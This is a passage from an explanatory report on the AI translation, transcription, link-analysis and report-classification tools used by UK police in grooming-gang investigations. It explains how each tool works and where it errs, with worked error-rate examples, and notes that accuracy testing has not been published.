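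Phone evidence accounts for only part of the delay, however, and reading it faster would not remove the waits for prosecutors and courts. In 2023/24, prosecutors took an average of 123 days after the police first submitted a child sexual abuse case to decide whether to charge. The division that handles especially complex cases took 556 days, almost double the previous year's figure. Casey's team heard in 2025 that courts were listing some serious exploitation cases, already prepared for trial, for as late as 2027. Some support workers had begun to advise victims against going through with a prosecution because of the delays.

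Gathering the girls' own evidence also takes time. In Southampton, specialist teams worked to build trust with those affected before taking formal statements, according to IBTimes UK. Forces with long experience of these cases told Casey they got better results by moving at the victim's pace. Software could free officers for this work if forces use the saved time for it.

### The statutory inquiry

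The Independent Inquiry into Grooming Gangs is now mainly responsible for investigating the failures of judgement. Jordans Solicitors' *Update on the Grooming Gang Inquiry* describes how survivors resigned from the inquiry's advisory panel in October 2025 and how candidates for chair withdrew. On 9 December 2025 the government named Baroness Anne Longfield, a former children's commissioner for England, as chair. Mahmood (2026) set 13 April 2026 as the inquiry's formal starting date.

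The Independent Inquiry into Grooming Gangs has a budget of £65 million, according to Eastern Eye's *Baroness Casey*. That is about seven times TOEX's annual grant, but spread over roughly three years. The inquiry's remit includes whether authorities failed to pursue cases for fear of causing ethnic tensions. It has promised to finish by March 2029, stream its hearings live, and publish findings as it goes along (Independent Inquiry into Grooming Gangs, 2026).

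The first local investigations will cover Oldham, London, and Bradford and Keighley (Local Government Lawyer, *Oldham, London, and Bradford and Keighley announced as first places*). Longfield added Wales and Birmingham on 30 September 2026 (One News Page, *Grooming gangs inquiry expands to Wales and Birmingham*, 2026). In October the inquiry made Keir Starmer a core participant (rajamiah, *THE NATIONAL INQUIRY PROMISED ACCOUNTABILITY. INSTEAD LONGFIELD HANDED LABOUR POLITICIANS PROTECTION*). Starmer ran the Crown Prosecution Service from 2008 to 2013. Core participant status gives him access to relevant evidence and the right to apply to have his lawyers question witnesses, but it is not a summons. Maggie Oliver, the former Greater Manchester detective, has the same status.

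The Home Office said public hearings will begin on 14 December 2026. According to Social Work Today, they will examine how national and local institutions responded to grooming gangs, and why those institutions did not consistently carry out more than 800 recommendations from the past two decades.

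## How do the translation and transcription tools work, and where do they fail?

TOEX Translate and TOEX Transcribe, the two tools that run on Microsoft's commercial models, are fast enough for officers to search material that nobody would otherwise have read. But their mistakes often look like normal English, and TOEX appears to have published no test of how many they make.

### From a seized phone to searchable English

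To use Translate, police must first copy the data from the phone. An officer then exports the messages as a CSV file, a table that usually has one message per line, and uploads it to the Capabilities Environment over an encrypted connection. The platform sends the text in bulk to Microsoft's translation service, and the officer saves the English translation to the force's own systems. The platform stores none of the data, according to TOEX's *Technical Enablers* (2024), which also lists keyword searches among Translate's features.

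TOEX used the tool in Operation Feldspar, an investigation into the sexual exploitation of Chinese women. TOEX's *Technical Support* reports that machine-translating 350,000 lines, or about 12.5 million characters, cost about £200. TOEX thought the police would probably not have used an interpreter for so much text.

The rate of £16 per million characters was about twice the average implied by the totals in TOEX's *Capabilities Environment Launch* (2024). TOEX has not explained the difference.

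TOEX's *Sexual Exploitation of Adults* appears to describe the same case, though it does not name the operation. The team translated 21 phone downloads, searched them for keywords, and marked 12 as having evidential value. These contained bank details, addresses and messages about arranging sexual services. The team also found large social media groups where people advertised women working in brothels alongside visa documents, property and tobacco. This account mentions "millions of lines of data", many more than the 350,000 translated in Feldspar. Either the team translated only part of the material or these were two separate cases.

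Even in English, 350,000 lines are too many to read, so officers search for words and read what comes up. A Derbyshire detective quoted in TOEX's *Feedback Survey Results* (2026) said the tool had "massively sped up" the review of phones. Without it, the detective said, the team would have sorted the messages with Google Translate "before formal translation". So in that investigation, officers used the tool's translations to decide which messages to send to a human translator.

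### How machine translation works

The TOEX Programme says Translate relies on Microsoft's neural machine translation. A neural network is a very large mathematical function with adjustable settings. Developers train it on huge numbers of sentences paired with their translations, changing the settings until its output comes close to the human versions. A trained system then handles a new message in four steps:

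1. It splits the text into pieces called tokens. A common word may be a single token, while a rare or misspelt one breaks into several fragments.
2. It turns each token into a list of numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers.
3. It adjusts those numbers according to the surrounding words, so that "bank" in a message about money has different numbers from "bank" in a message about a river.
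4. It calculates how likely each possible English token is to come next, adds a likely one, and repeats the calculation until the sentence is complete.

In mathematical terms, the probability of a whole translation is the product of the probabilities of its parts:

P(translation | message) = P(word 1 | message) × P(word 2 | message, word 1) × P(word 3 | message, words 1 and 2) × …

The system searches for a translation with a high total and has no separate step for checking what the sender meant. If a word has a common meaning and a rare criminal one, the system will usually choose the common meaning unless the rest of the message makes the criminal one more likely. The English will generally be fluent even when the meaning is wrong, because the system learned from fluent English. Older translation software often produced garbled sentences, so readers could at least tell that something was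 wrong.

### One message, two possible mistakes

Suppose a phone contains this invented message in Chinese: "The new tea has arrived. Come and drink tonight." In the slang of the Chinese sex trade, "tea" can mean a woman selling sex. A translation system might give "tea" a 95% probability at that point in the sentence and "girl" well under 1%, so it would translate the message literally. If the sender is running a brothel, the officer would miss a relevant message, and a search for "girl", "sex" or "client" would not find it.

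The same message might come from someone who owns a tea shop. A system trained on many escort adverts could translate it as "The new girl has arrived. Come and see her tonight", making the shopkeeper look like a suspect.

The false alarm is easier to correct. An officer who finds the message about the new girl will probably send it for formal translation, and a Chinese linguist with the rest of the conversation can see that the man sells tea. Officers don't send the other message to a linguist because they haven't noticed it.

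A keyword search compounds these errors with its own. In a made-up example, if a phone holds 100 relevant messages and the translation leaves 80 of them recognisable, a search that catches three-quarters of those 80 will find 60. The officer has no indication that the other 40 exist. A colleague who knows the slang can suggest searching for "tea", in English or in the original Chinese, but the officer will then have to read many messages that really are about tea. The original text is therefore still worth searching after translation.

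### Where translation goes wrong

Slang causes trouble because it gives a new meaning to a word that appears thousands of times in the system's training data. Dialect words and informal spellings also cause trouble because they may hardly appear in that data.

TOEX's *Technical Enablers* (2023) describes an early job in which a police force needed 6,000 lines of "Iraqi text" translated. The force had been quoted £2,000 and two weeks for a human translation, but the Translate tool finished in under five minutes for 83p. TOEX did not report whether the text was Arabic or Kurdish, or how good the English translation was. Iraqi Arabic has everyday words that formal Arabic lacks, such as "maku" ("there isn't any"), and a system that misread it could translate a refusal as an offer.

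Many people also type their language in Latin letters, with no agreed spelling. A person writing Urdu this way may put "nahi", "nahin" or "nhi" for "not". Arabic speakers use digits for sounds that English letters do not cover, so "habibi" ("my dear") becomes "7abibi". When a word has several spellings, the software has fewer examples of each to learn from. Latin letters can also remove information that the original script contains. Written Chinese has different characters for "he", "she" and "it", but all three are "ta" in Latin letters, so "ta dao le" could mean that a man, a girl or a parcel has arrived.

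The software needs to know which language it is translating before it starts, and mixed languages make this harder. Microsoft's service can detect the language automatically, according to Microsoft's *Language support*, but a message of only a few words gives it little evidence. The Romanian for "I have 2 girls" is "am 2 fete", and both "am" and "fete" are also English words. If the software mistook the message for English, it would leave it unchanged, and a search for "girls" would miss it. The risk is greater when people switch between two languages from one message to the next.

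Short messages are hard to interpret even in a single language. The lines in Feldspar averaged about 36 characters, and a message such as "bring her at 8, same place" depends on what came before. Software that translates each line separately cannot use the previous message to work out who "her" is or which meaning of a word is right, though a human translator reading the whole conversation usually can.

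The Ministry of Justice recently tested AI on similarly difficult material, but started from audio. The ministry's *Using AI to analyse foreign-language audio* (2026) describes how analysts ran recordings with slang, people talking over each other, and poor sound through models from several leading AI providers, then compared the results with human translations. The ministry concluded that tools which do well on standard benchmarks do not always do as well on such recordings, and that people still have to interpret meaning and nuance. Its account includes no scores and does not name the models, so it supports caution about Translate without giving an error rate.

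The ministry's project also involved translating foreign-language voice notes. Software has to transcribe these first, a step that written messages don't need, and any word it gets wrong carries over into the translation.

### How speech recognition works

An officer uploads an audio or video file to Transcribe, which sends it to Microsoft's Video Indexer. Video Indexer runs the sound through Microsoft's speech-to-text model and returns a transcript. TOEX intended the tool for interviews with victims and suspects, body-worn camera footage, and calls to police control rooms.

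The tools can save a lot of time. A Metropolitan Police detective sergeant said a typist can take up to a day to transcribe half an hour of interview audio, according to the House of Lords Public Services Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025). One of Transcribe's first users outside the programme had a finished product about an hour after downloading the recording, and estimated that a typist would have needed eight to ten hours (TOEX (2024)).

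Speech recognition software typically cuts the recording into overlapping slices, each a few hundredths of a second long, and measures how much energy the sound has at different pitches. A neural network uses these measurements to calculate which sounds or pieces of words are likely. The software then chooses a sequence of words that fits the sounds and is likely to occur in the language. For an interview, it also has to work out who is speaking.

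Because the software favours probable sentences, it can turn broken speech into complete sentences that the speaker didn't say. Lauren Harrington, a linguist at the University of York, gave the Lords committee an example from her experiments (Harrington, in *Written evidence (POL0002)*). A speaker broke off in the middle of a word: "He does a cooki- he does cooking now." The software transcribed this as: "He does a cookie. He is cooking now." This error is harmless, but the same process could complete a half-spoken name or place in an interview about abuse.

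### Word error rate

Researchers usually measure a transcript by its word error rate. They compare it with a careful human version and count the words the software replaced (substitutions, S), left out (deletions, D) and added (insertions, I). They then divide the total by the number of words the person actually spoke (N):

Word error rate = (S + D + I) ÷ N

Suppose a girl says, "He did not take me to that flat," and the software transcribes it as, "He did take me to the flat then." It has deleted "not", substituted "the" for "that", and inserted "then". Three errors divided by the eight words she spoke gives an error rate of 37.5%.

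The error rate counts every error equally. The changes to "that" and "then" hardly matter, but losing "not" reverses the girl's account. A better system whose only mistake was dropping "not" would score 12.5%, and its transcript would be just as misleading. In a 5,000-word interview, a single missing "not" would add only 0.02 percentage points to the error rate.

### Accents, noise and distress

Harrington's evidence includes mistakes from several of her studies, which used different software.

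| What the person said | What the software wrote | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| "onion bhaji" | "Nicki Minaj" | Noise in a pub |
| "dragon curry" | "drug coverage" | Noise in a pub |
| "muddy" | "moody" | West Yorkshire accent |
| "it's a bit cut and chop with staff" | "it's bitter cutting chocolate stuff" | West Yorkshire accent |

A reader would probably question "Nicki Minaj" on a pub menu. "Moody" is harder to spot as an error, and "drug coverage" could lead a detective to look for drugs.

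In *Automatic transcription in policing contexts*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley measured how common the hard-to-spot errors are. Their 2026 test used recordings of 13 men aged 19 to 29 from Bradford and Leicester, all speakers of Punjabi English. The researchers cut each recording to at most five minutes of one person's voice and ran it through a system called CrisperWhisper. The overall error rate was 10.3%, and about 60% of the errors were substitutions. Of those, 32.4% changed the meaning considerably but still made sense in context.

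At these rates, a 1,000-word transcript would contain about 100 errors, 20 of which would still read naturally. Half an hour of continuous speech at 150 words a minute would contain about 90 of these natural-sounding errors. The result does not transfer directly to Transcribe, which uses a different model. But the recordings were also easier to transcribe than much police material, because they came from research interviews and had only one voice at a time.

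Error rates for some speakers are far higher than the average. When Harrington tested OpenAI's Whisper, another speech recognition system, its error rate for one man who mumbled was 30%. She also told the committee that such systems generally perform worse for children, ethnic minorities and people with accents. This matters for TOEX because the victims in grooming cases are children. A frightened 14-year-old who whispers, cries or stops mid-sentence combines several of the conditions that Harrington says affect accuracy.

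Harrington was most doubtful about poor recordings. She saw no place at present for AI in transcribing them, and urged "extreme caution" with body-worn video, where the important speech may be far from the microphone. TOEX has named body-worn video as one of the uses for Transcribe. The tool could still help an officer find the relevant part of several hours of footage, but the officer would then need to listen to it.

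Police have reported similar problems. In September 2025, Superintendent Mark Kenny of Greater Manchester Police told the Lords committee that his force had recently looked at AI transcription and found a high error rate, partly because of regional accents. The force was not using AI to produce interview transcripts. Detective Inspector Richard Kempshall described informal trials in the Metropolitan Police's specialist crime units. Officers received transcripts much sooner than they did from typists, but the transcripts contained more errors, and the software had added a nonexistent third person to a conversation.

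Neither officer gave an error rate or named the software. The Metropolitan Police gets its automatic transcription from the company Axon, so Kempshall was probably not talking about TOEX's tool. His point about the extra speaker still applies to police interviews in general. A suspect, two officers, a solicitor and an interpreter may all be present, and a transcript with every word right is still misleading if it attributes the solicitor's words to the suspect.

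In a Hertfordshire pilot, a system called ADA transcribed video calls with victims of domestic abuse and drafted their witness statements. *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) found small omissions and errors, some of which the AI had invented. Experienced officers wrote better statements. Transcribe avoids some of these risks because it does not compose statements. The evaluation also noted that most transcription tools automatically remove swear words, although a witness statement should report an offender's exact language. In sexual exploitation cases, this may remove evidence.

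### Human checking

Police and researchers agree that a person must check the output, but people can miss errors. Harrington's group gave people a machine transcript and asked them to correct it. The software had transcribed "But yeah, no" as "Yeah I know", which turned a denial into an acknowledgement, and only 40% of the participants corrected it. People tend to hear the words they have just read, an effect psychologists call priming.

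Typists and police officers make mistakes too. In one case Harrington described, the police thought a recording was about quantities of drugs, but an independent expert found that the men were discussing how much they could lift in the gym. Kempshall said he had found multiple errors in transcripts at a trial the week before he gave evidence. The sensible comparison is therefore between software with a human check and an overworked officer or typist. The software may well be more accurate on a clear recording of a calm adult, but probably not on a noisy recording.

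Translations are harder to check than transcripts. An officer can replay an English interview and compare it with the transcript, but an officer who does not read Chinese cannot check the translation of a Chinese message. A linguist has to do that, and the police use Translate largely because they cannot afford to have linguists read everything.

### What TOEX has published on accuracy

The closest TOEX comes to an accuracy result for Transcribe is a 2024 comment from one user, who compared its output with a proofread interview and was "very impressed with the transcription accuracy". TOEX gave no error count or details of the recording. If the recording was clear, a good result would not show how well the tool transcribes a distressed child's speech.

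The programme's 2026 evaluation reports on 15 performance indicators, including ones for arrests and other disruptions, staffing, the number of users and the timely release of new tools. None covers the accuracy of translations or transcripts. TOEX also checks whether the data is safe by putting every tool through a data protection assessment and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into the system.

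The Home Office's AI team commissioned independent consultants from Open Innovation to evaluate both tools, and TOEX's *Latest E-Magazine Published* summarised the evaluation in 2025. The consultants concluded that the tools save time and improve investigations when forces use them well, and they estimated the monetary value of the translated text. The summary gives no error rates for either tool, though the full evaluation may. The claim that the tools improve investigations is difficult to judge without knowing how much they miss.

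This emphasis is common in British policing. The College of Policing, which was due to finish reviewing AI investigation tools in April 2026, noted that forces' own evaluations mostly measure productivity. In March, the University of York's *Speech recognition in policing* (2026) announced a policy brief calling for careful management and human oversight. It also noted that some forces were already using speech recognition despite concerns about its accuracy and fairness.

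TOEX could test Translate fairly cheaply. Linguists could translate a few thousand messages from closed cases without seeing the machine translations, and mark the ones that mattered to the investigation. TOEX could then run a keyword search on the machine translations and count how many of the marked messages the search missed in each language. It would need to repeat the test from time to time, because Microsoft can change the underlying models.

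## How do the tools find links between suspects and flag missed reports?

Once messages and interviews are in English text, detectives still have to work out who knew whom, and whether a report that a colleague treated as routine involved child exploitation. TOEX has four tools for this. DART summarises the contents of a phone. Scan Assist and the TOEX Data Platform build networks of people from police reports, and ICE checks recent reports for signs of child sexual exploitation that staff overlooked. All four produce leads for officers to check, and TOEX appears to have published no error rate for any of them.

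### DART

An officer starts with a phone extraction, which is a copy of a phone's contents made by forensic software. DART accepts files directly from Cellebrite, a widely used brand of this software, and has templates for data from other products. The officer can upload a list of keywords or use one of DART's built-in lists, which TOEX has grouped by type of crime. According to TOEX's launch notice, DART then returns a summary under eight headings: text analysis, banking details, cryptocurrency, telephone numbers, email addresses, vehicles, social media and locations. The text analysis counts words and shows how often each keyword appears.

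The South East regional team first used DART on seven phone downloads, in a case about a group that shared indecent images of children. The tool scanned thousands of lines of chat for number plates, bank details, addresses and social media names, and highlighted messages containing keywords about exploitation. According to TOEX (2024), this saved the analyst from reading every message, which in such a case also means less exposure to distressing material.

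TOEX has not explained how DART recognises these details, but most of them have a fixed form that ordinary software can search for. A British mobile number is 07 followed by nine more digits, and a modern number plate is two letters, two digits and three letters. Such a search is fast and also works on messages in other languages, since a Romanian speaker types a phone number the same way as an English speaker. It can also produce false matches. In the message "see you at10 the usual place", the characters "at10 the" have the form of a number plate. The search would also miss a phone number written out in words.

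The Home Office's *Police to get cutting edge technology to tackle grooming gangs* gave DART as an example of an "AI-enabled" tool, but the TOEX Programme does not count it among the four tools that use machine learning. The difference may come from an earlier leaflet in which TOEX said DART had "entity recognition and extraction", a phrase that can refer to a trained model or to a set of fixed patterns.

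None of the eight headings is a chart of who knows whom, so officers probably have to work out many of the promised relationships between suspects themselves. Suppose the summaries of two suspects' phones both contain the number 07700 900142. The officer has to go back to the messages to find out whether it belongs, for example, to a girl both men were contacting or to a takeaway.

### Scan Assist

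Scan Assist searches intelligence reports for links. An analyst uploads a spreadsheet with the reference, date and text of each report. The tool picks out people, addresses and other details, charts the links between them, and detects "cohorts", groups of people who appear together across several reports. Analysts can also upload a list of people they are already interested in, and export the results to i2, a charting program for investigators. TOEX's *New E-Magazine Published*, which announced the launch in early 2026, says the reports can come from any number of police systems.

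This helps with the disconnected police systems that Casey criticised, because almost any system can export a reference, a date and some text. Someone still has to choose and export the reports, and Scan Assist can't find links to any that aren't uploaded.

Scan Assist uses entity extraction to pick out names and other details. The model typically labels each word, for example as "person", "place" or "neither". Developers train it on reports that people have labelled by hand, and it learns to use the surrounding words to choose a label. Chelsea is a person in "Chelsea got into the car" but a place in "they drove to Chelsea". A fixed pattern cannot distinguish the two, so Scan Assist needs machine learning for this job, which DART may do largely without machine learning.

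Here are three invented reports and the details the software should extract from them.

| Report | Text | Details extracted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March, care worker | "Megan, 14, has a new boyfriend called Ryan. He rings her from 07700 900142." | Megan; Ryan; 07700 900142 |
| 11 March, traffic stop | "Silver Corsa, ZZ19 ABC. Driver Daniel Marsh, mobile 07700 900142." | Daniel Marsh; 07700 900142; ZZ19 ABC |
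| 20 March, hotel | "Craig Dunn paid cash for a room for two girls. Left in ZZ19 ABC." | Craig Dunn; ZZ19 ABC |

The first two reports share a phone number, and the last two share a car. The software can therefore draw this chain:

Megan – 07700 900142 – Daniel Marsh – ZZ19 ABC – Craig Dunn

No report mentions both Megan and Dunn, and an officer who read the three reports weeks apart could easily miss the connection. The chain gives a detective good reason to ask whether "Ryan" is Marsh and whether Megan was one of the girls at the hotel, but it doesn't prove either. Marsh may have bought the phone second-hand, and the Corsa could be a hire car that both men happened to use.

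### False links and missing links

A typing mistake can remove a real link or create a false one. If the care worker's report gives the number as 07700 900124, with the last two digits swapped, the link between Megan and Marsh disappears. If that number belongs to a plumber who once reported a stolen van, the chart will connect Megan to the plumber instead.

Common names may cause more false links than typing mistakes. Suppose 15 different men called David Smith each appear in one report. Software that matched people by name alone would treat them as one man and draw 15 × 14 ÷ 2 = 105 links between the reports, all of them false. Requiring the same date of birth would remove most of these, but it would also lose true links wherever a report gives no date of birth. There is a similar trade-off with spelling, because a strict rule treats "Danny Marsh" and "Daniel Marsh" as different people,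 while a loose one may merge two brothers.

Some links are correct but meaningless. The address of a children's home may appear in hundreds of reports, and a chart that includes it will connect every child who has lived there with every member of staff. A taxi firm's phone number has a similar effect. An analyst who knows the area will spot these links quickly, but an officer new to the tool may not. TOEX has not published the rules Scan Assist uses to decide that two mentions refer to the same person.

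The software also has to find the details in the first place. Researchers measure this in two ways:

Precision = correct items extracted ÷ all items extracted

Recall = correct items extracted ÷ all items really in the text

Published results vary widely. *Computational text analysis on unstructured police data* (Lukmanjaya, Halmich and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 studies of software that reads police text. In one of them, Neves Oliveira and colleagues used 3,083 reports from Fortaleza, Brazil, and achieved a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.67. Their task was harder than Scan Assist's because their software also had to identify each person's role, such as victim or parent. Xing and colleagues achieved 0.93 and 0.92, but on only 110 records of emergency responses in Beijing.

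Even software with good recall can miss many links that depend on several items. To connect Megan to Dunn, it must extract the phone number twice and the number plate twice. If it finds each item 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will complete the chain 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). With the recall from Fortaleza, that would fall to 20%. The true figure here is probably much better, because phone numbers and plates are easier to find than names, but many real links depend on names.

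The tool can still be useful at these rates, because without it, often nobody compares the reports. A West Mercia superintendent told TOEX that the first use of an earlier version turned up a 13-year-old who "clearly should have been" known to the child exploitation team. TOEX did not say how many other names came up in that search or how many were false leads. It is considering predictive analytics and AI-written summaries of intelligence for later versions. Summaries would add a risk because they can leave out a report, whereas a chart lets the analyst go back to the report behind each link.

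### The Data Platform

With Scan Assist, the analyst chooses which reports to upload. The TOEX Data Platform already holds the records of its nine forces, listed by TOEX as West Mercia, Warwickshire, Cambridgeshire, Bedfordshire, Hertfordshire, Kent, Essex, Suffolk and Norfolk. The platform adds other material, including records of organised crime groups and missing people. It also gives records a harm score and an "RFG" score. In policing, RFG usually stands for the recency, frequency and gravity of a person's offending.

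TOEX's lead developer, Jack Lambourne, presented Scan Assist as a way to avoid building "expensive data platforms". TOEX's own platform is fairly cheap to run, at about £11,000 a month according to the TOEX Programme, although that figure may exclude staff and the cost of building it. Cost is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the platform covers only nine forces. All nine kept their records in the same system, Athena, which made the records easier to combine. TOEX says the design would also work with other systems, but it has not extended the platform to forces that use them.

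In 2025 TOEX gave the nine forces a new product for child sexual exploitation, which uses Scan Assist's extraction technology. TOEX describes a "cohort algorithm" that works roughly as follows:

1. It collects the past 90 days of intelligence reports about child sexual exploitation, sexual offences involving children, and missing-person reports with an exploitation flag.
2. It looks up all the other records that the platform holds on the people in those reports.
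3. It finds "high density anchor persons", who have unusually many connections.
4. It follows their links outward "until density diminishes", and treats the people it has reached as a group.

The second step matters because most people appear in very few reports about exploitation. A man may appear in one such report and also have a speeding offence and a drugs arrest on record. The exploitation report alone doesn't link him to anyone, but the record of his drugs arrest may show that he shares an address with two other suspects.

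TOEX has not published its measure of density. The usual one in network analysis divides the links that exist by the links that could exist. For a group of n people with L links between them:

Density = 2L ÷ n(n − 1)

If five people have eight of the ten possible links between them, the group's density is 0.8. Adding a sixth person who knows only one of the five lowers it to 9 ÷ 15 = 0.6, and adding a seventh with one link lowers it to 10 ÷ 21 = 0.48. An algorithm that stopped adding people when the density would fall below 0.5 would leave out the seventh person. He might be a neighbour with nothing to do with the crimes, or the flat's owner, who is careful to deal with only one member of the group. A lower limit would include him, but it would also include many more neighbours.

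The people with the most links are not necessarily the worst offenders. A girl who has gone missing 30 times may have more police records than any of the men exploiting her, so the algorithm may well start from victims. This is useful for safeguarding and can lead detectives to the men, but officers need to read the records before treating anyone in the group as a suspect. A person can also have many links because the police have focused on them heavily.

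The 90-day limit makes the product better suited to current abuse than to old cases. The product can use older records only for people who also appear in a recent report. The West Yorkshire search that Casey recommended covered seven years and included girls the police had not heard about for a long time. The cohort algorithm would miss many of those girls.

TOEX also says the platform supports "explainable machine-learning (i.e. predictive analytics)" to identify hidden harm, which people then assess. It does not say what the models predict. They could estimate a child's risk of exploitation or an adult's risk of offending. Predicting offending would raise much stronger objections about treating people as suspects because of past police records. Human review is a safeguard in both cases, but its value depends on how much the reviewer knows about the reasons for a score.

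Limited access may partly explain why TOEX considers the platform underused. In January 2025 only Norfolk and Suffolk could open its main dashboards directly, and TOEX was still producing monthly PDF packs. TOEX planned to give named users in the other seven forces direct access by that spring. Officers now need only a Microsoft licence, which forces already have, so the remaining obstacles are probably training, habit and doubts about the platform's future.

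### ICE

ICE, the Intelligence Classification Engine, looks for reports that should have been flagged for child sexual exploitation but weren't. Staff first read and flag reports as usual. Designated intelligence staff then run ICE on the crime and intelligence reports from the past 24 hours. If ICE finds signs of exploitation in an unflagged report, it prompts the user to reread the report and decide whether to add the flag. TOEX calls this a "secondary safeguard".

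ICE is a text classifier, a model that sorts documents into categories, and it works in two stages. The first is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. Developers train a tree on reports that people have already sorted into relevant and irrelevant. The training program tries many questions, keeps the one that best separates the two groups, and repeats this on each resulting group.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 training reports are relevant. The question "Does the report mention anyone under 16?" might put 200 reports in the "yes" group, 90 of them relevant, and 800 in the "no" group, 10 of them relevant. Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group is, equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the proportion of relevant reports. Before the split, it is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Afterwards, the average for the two groups, weighted by size, is about 0.12, so the groups are less mixed on average.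 The next question for the "yes" group might be whether the report mentions a hotel.

People can follow a small tree and see why it picked out a report. But its simple questions take little account of context. A report that says "the 14-year-old was at the hotel with her parents when the car was stolen" could pass both tests. ICE therefore has a language model check the tree's output. A language model learns from large amounts of text how words relate to each other, and can use the whole passage to distinguish a family holiday from possible abuse. TOEX hosts the model itself, so it presumably doesn't need to send sensitive reports to an outside AI company.

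TOEX describes ICE as "transparent" and "explainable". Those words fit the tree well but the language model less well, because nobody can trace its answer through a short list of questions. If the tree passes on only the reports it flags as relevant, the language model can remove false alarms but cannot recover reports the tree missed. For example, a tree might catch 95% of relevant reports and wrongly flag 20% of the others. If the language model then kept 95% of the correct alerts and 25% of the false ones, ICE would detect 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 90% of relevant reports and wrongly flag 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of the others.

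### The arithmetic of rare events

Even at those rates, most of the alerts would be wrong, because few of the reports that staff have checked and left unflagged are relevant. Suppose a force receives 1,000 reports in a day, 20 of which concern child sexual exploitation, and staff flag 18 of those 20. Of the 982 unflagged reports, 2 are relevant.

- Correct alerts: 90% of 2 = 1.8
- False alerts: 5% of 980 = 49
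- Total: 50.8, or about 51

Of the 50.8 alerts, 1.8 are right, or 3.5%. This percentage falls as staff get better at flagging reports, because they leave fewer relevant reports for ICE to find.

An officer who spent three minutes on each alert would need about two and a half hours a day, compared with 49 hours to reread all 982 reports. The two and a half hours may be well spent if they turn up nearly two reports about children at risk. But an officer who has correctly dismissed 27 alerts may wrongly dismiss the 28th out of habit. If officers recognised only two-thirds of the correct alerts, ICE would help them find 1.2 reports a day instead of 1.8.

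Reducing false alarms makes more difference than improving detection. This table keeps the detection rate at 90%.

| False alarm rate | False alerts a day | Correct alerts a day | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49 | 1.8 | 3.5% |
| 1% | 9.8 | 1.8 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 1.8 | 65% |

Overall accuracy would be a misleading measure of such a tool. In the example with a 5% false alarm rate, ICE classifies about 95% of the 982 reports correctly. A program that never raised an alert would classify 980 of them correctly, or 99.8%, but would miss the two it should have flagged.

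ICE may also miss some of the same reports as the staff it is meant to support. TOEX has not described the reports it used to train the tool. If it used flags from past police work, reports that officers had wrongly left unflagged would have been labelled irrelevant in the training data. For example, if an officer had regarded a 15-year-old as a willing girlfriend and not flagged the report, the model could have learned to leave similar reports unflagged.

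### Who uses ICE

TOEX intended forces to run ICE every day, but they do not seem to do so. The savings total in the launch notice suggests that TOEX released ICE around September 2025. A single force running it daily from October through March would have used it 182 times, but the TOEX Programme counted only 147 uses nationwide in 2025-26. Forces were either still testing ICE or had not made it part of their daily routine.

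Limited access explains some of this. At the launch, TOEX gave ICE only to a "subset of users" because of its "niche" purpose. In April 2026 the TOEX Programme wrote that all four machine-learning tools were available to everyone on the platform. TOEX may have widened access by then, or the statement may mean that any user can ask for the tool. Either way, most registered users are probably investigators with no reason to check a force's daily intelligence reports.

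### Published error rates

Few researchers have tested anything like ICE, so there is little basis for guessing its real error rates. *Artificial intelligence and child sexual abuse* (Wolbers, Cubitt and Cahill, 2025) reviewed 33 studies on detecting or investigating abuse or abusers. Most of the software analysed images and videos, or looked for grooming in online conversations. Several text classifiers identified abuse material from file names or file paths, some of them well, but file names chosen by offenders are very different from police officers' accounts of worrying incidents.

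Only one of the 33 studies dealt with written reports of abuse. The researchers used a large language model to classify reports to a hotline by subject, degree of criminality and impact, and concluded that the method was a suitable starting point but had limited efficacy. This study is the closest match to ICE in the review, and its result is not encouraging, though language models have improved a great deal since 2023. Of the studies reviewed, 28 included some evaluation, but only seven tested their software in real or nearly real conditions. Wolbers and colleagues recommended that agencies evaluate the performance of such tools before adopting them.

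Studies of police reports on other subjects look more promising. Lukmanjaya and colleagues rated 47 of their 61 studies as having moderate or high performance, but a tool could be rated "moderate" with a score just above 0.5, even if it missed almost half of what it was meant to find. They listed 17 studies on domestic violence and none on child sexual exploitation. Nineteen studies reported insufficient or inconsistent training data, and ten reported that their results might not apply to new data.

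Karystianis and colleagues got some of the best results, using hand-written rules to find mentions of mental illness, injuries and types of abuse in almost half a million domestic violence reports from New South Wales. Their precision was between 85% and 98%. Those figures cannot be applied to ICE, because abuse and injuries are common in domestic violence reports, and precision falls when relevant reports are rarer. If 500 of 1,000 reports were relevant, a classifier that detected 90% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would raise 450 correct alerts and 25 false ones, a precision of 95%. With 2 relevant reports in 982, the same classifier would have a precision of 3.5%.

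TOEX has given two performance figures for other software. In July 2024 it claimed that Transcribe was 98% accurate on average in English, but did not describe the recordings or how it measured accuracy. The same month, it reported that Dragon-Spotter, a Swansea University program it was about to try, had recognised over 91% of the grooming language in a conversation in initial tests. TOEX gave no false alarm rate, so readers cannot tell how many innocent conversations the program would flag. TOEX's *14th E-Magazine Published* describes another system, Operation Pentelic, which uses a large language model to help rank chat-room users by the risk they pose to children, but gives no error rate.

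TOEX could measure some of ICE's performance from ordinary use. All TOEX's tools feed an audit application that records information about each use. If those records included how often an alert led someone to add a flag, TOEX could calculate ICE's precision with little extra work. Measuring the reports that ICE misses would be harder. In the invented example, 931 reports a day produce no alert, and an average of 0.2 of them are relevant, so a person would have to read over 4,600 reports to find one miss. It would take less work to hide the flags on several hundred reports that staff had flagged correctly and count how many ICE detected. This would probably overstate ICE's detection rate a little, because reports that staff recognised the first time are likely to be easier than the ones they overlooked.

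## How much time and money do the tools save?

In August 2025 the Home Office announced that the TOEX tools had saved more than £20 million and 16,000 hours of investigators' time. By 20 April 2026 TOEX's total had reached £61.09 million. Nearly all of that is an estimate of what human translators would have charged, often for text that the police would never have paid anyone to translate, so the true saving is probably much smaller. Neither TOEX nor the Home Office has published enough information to calculate it.

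### The official totals

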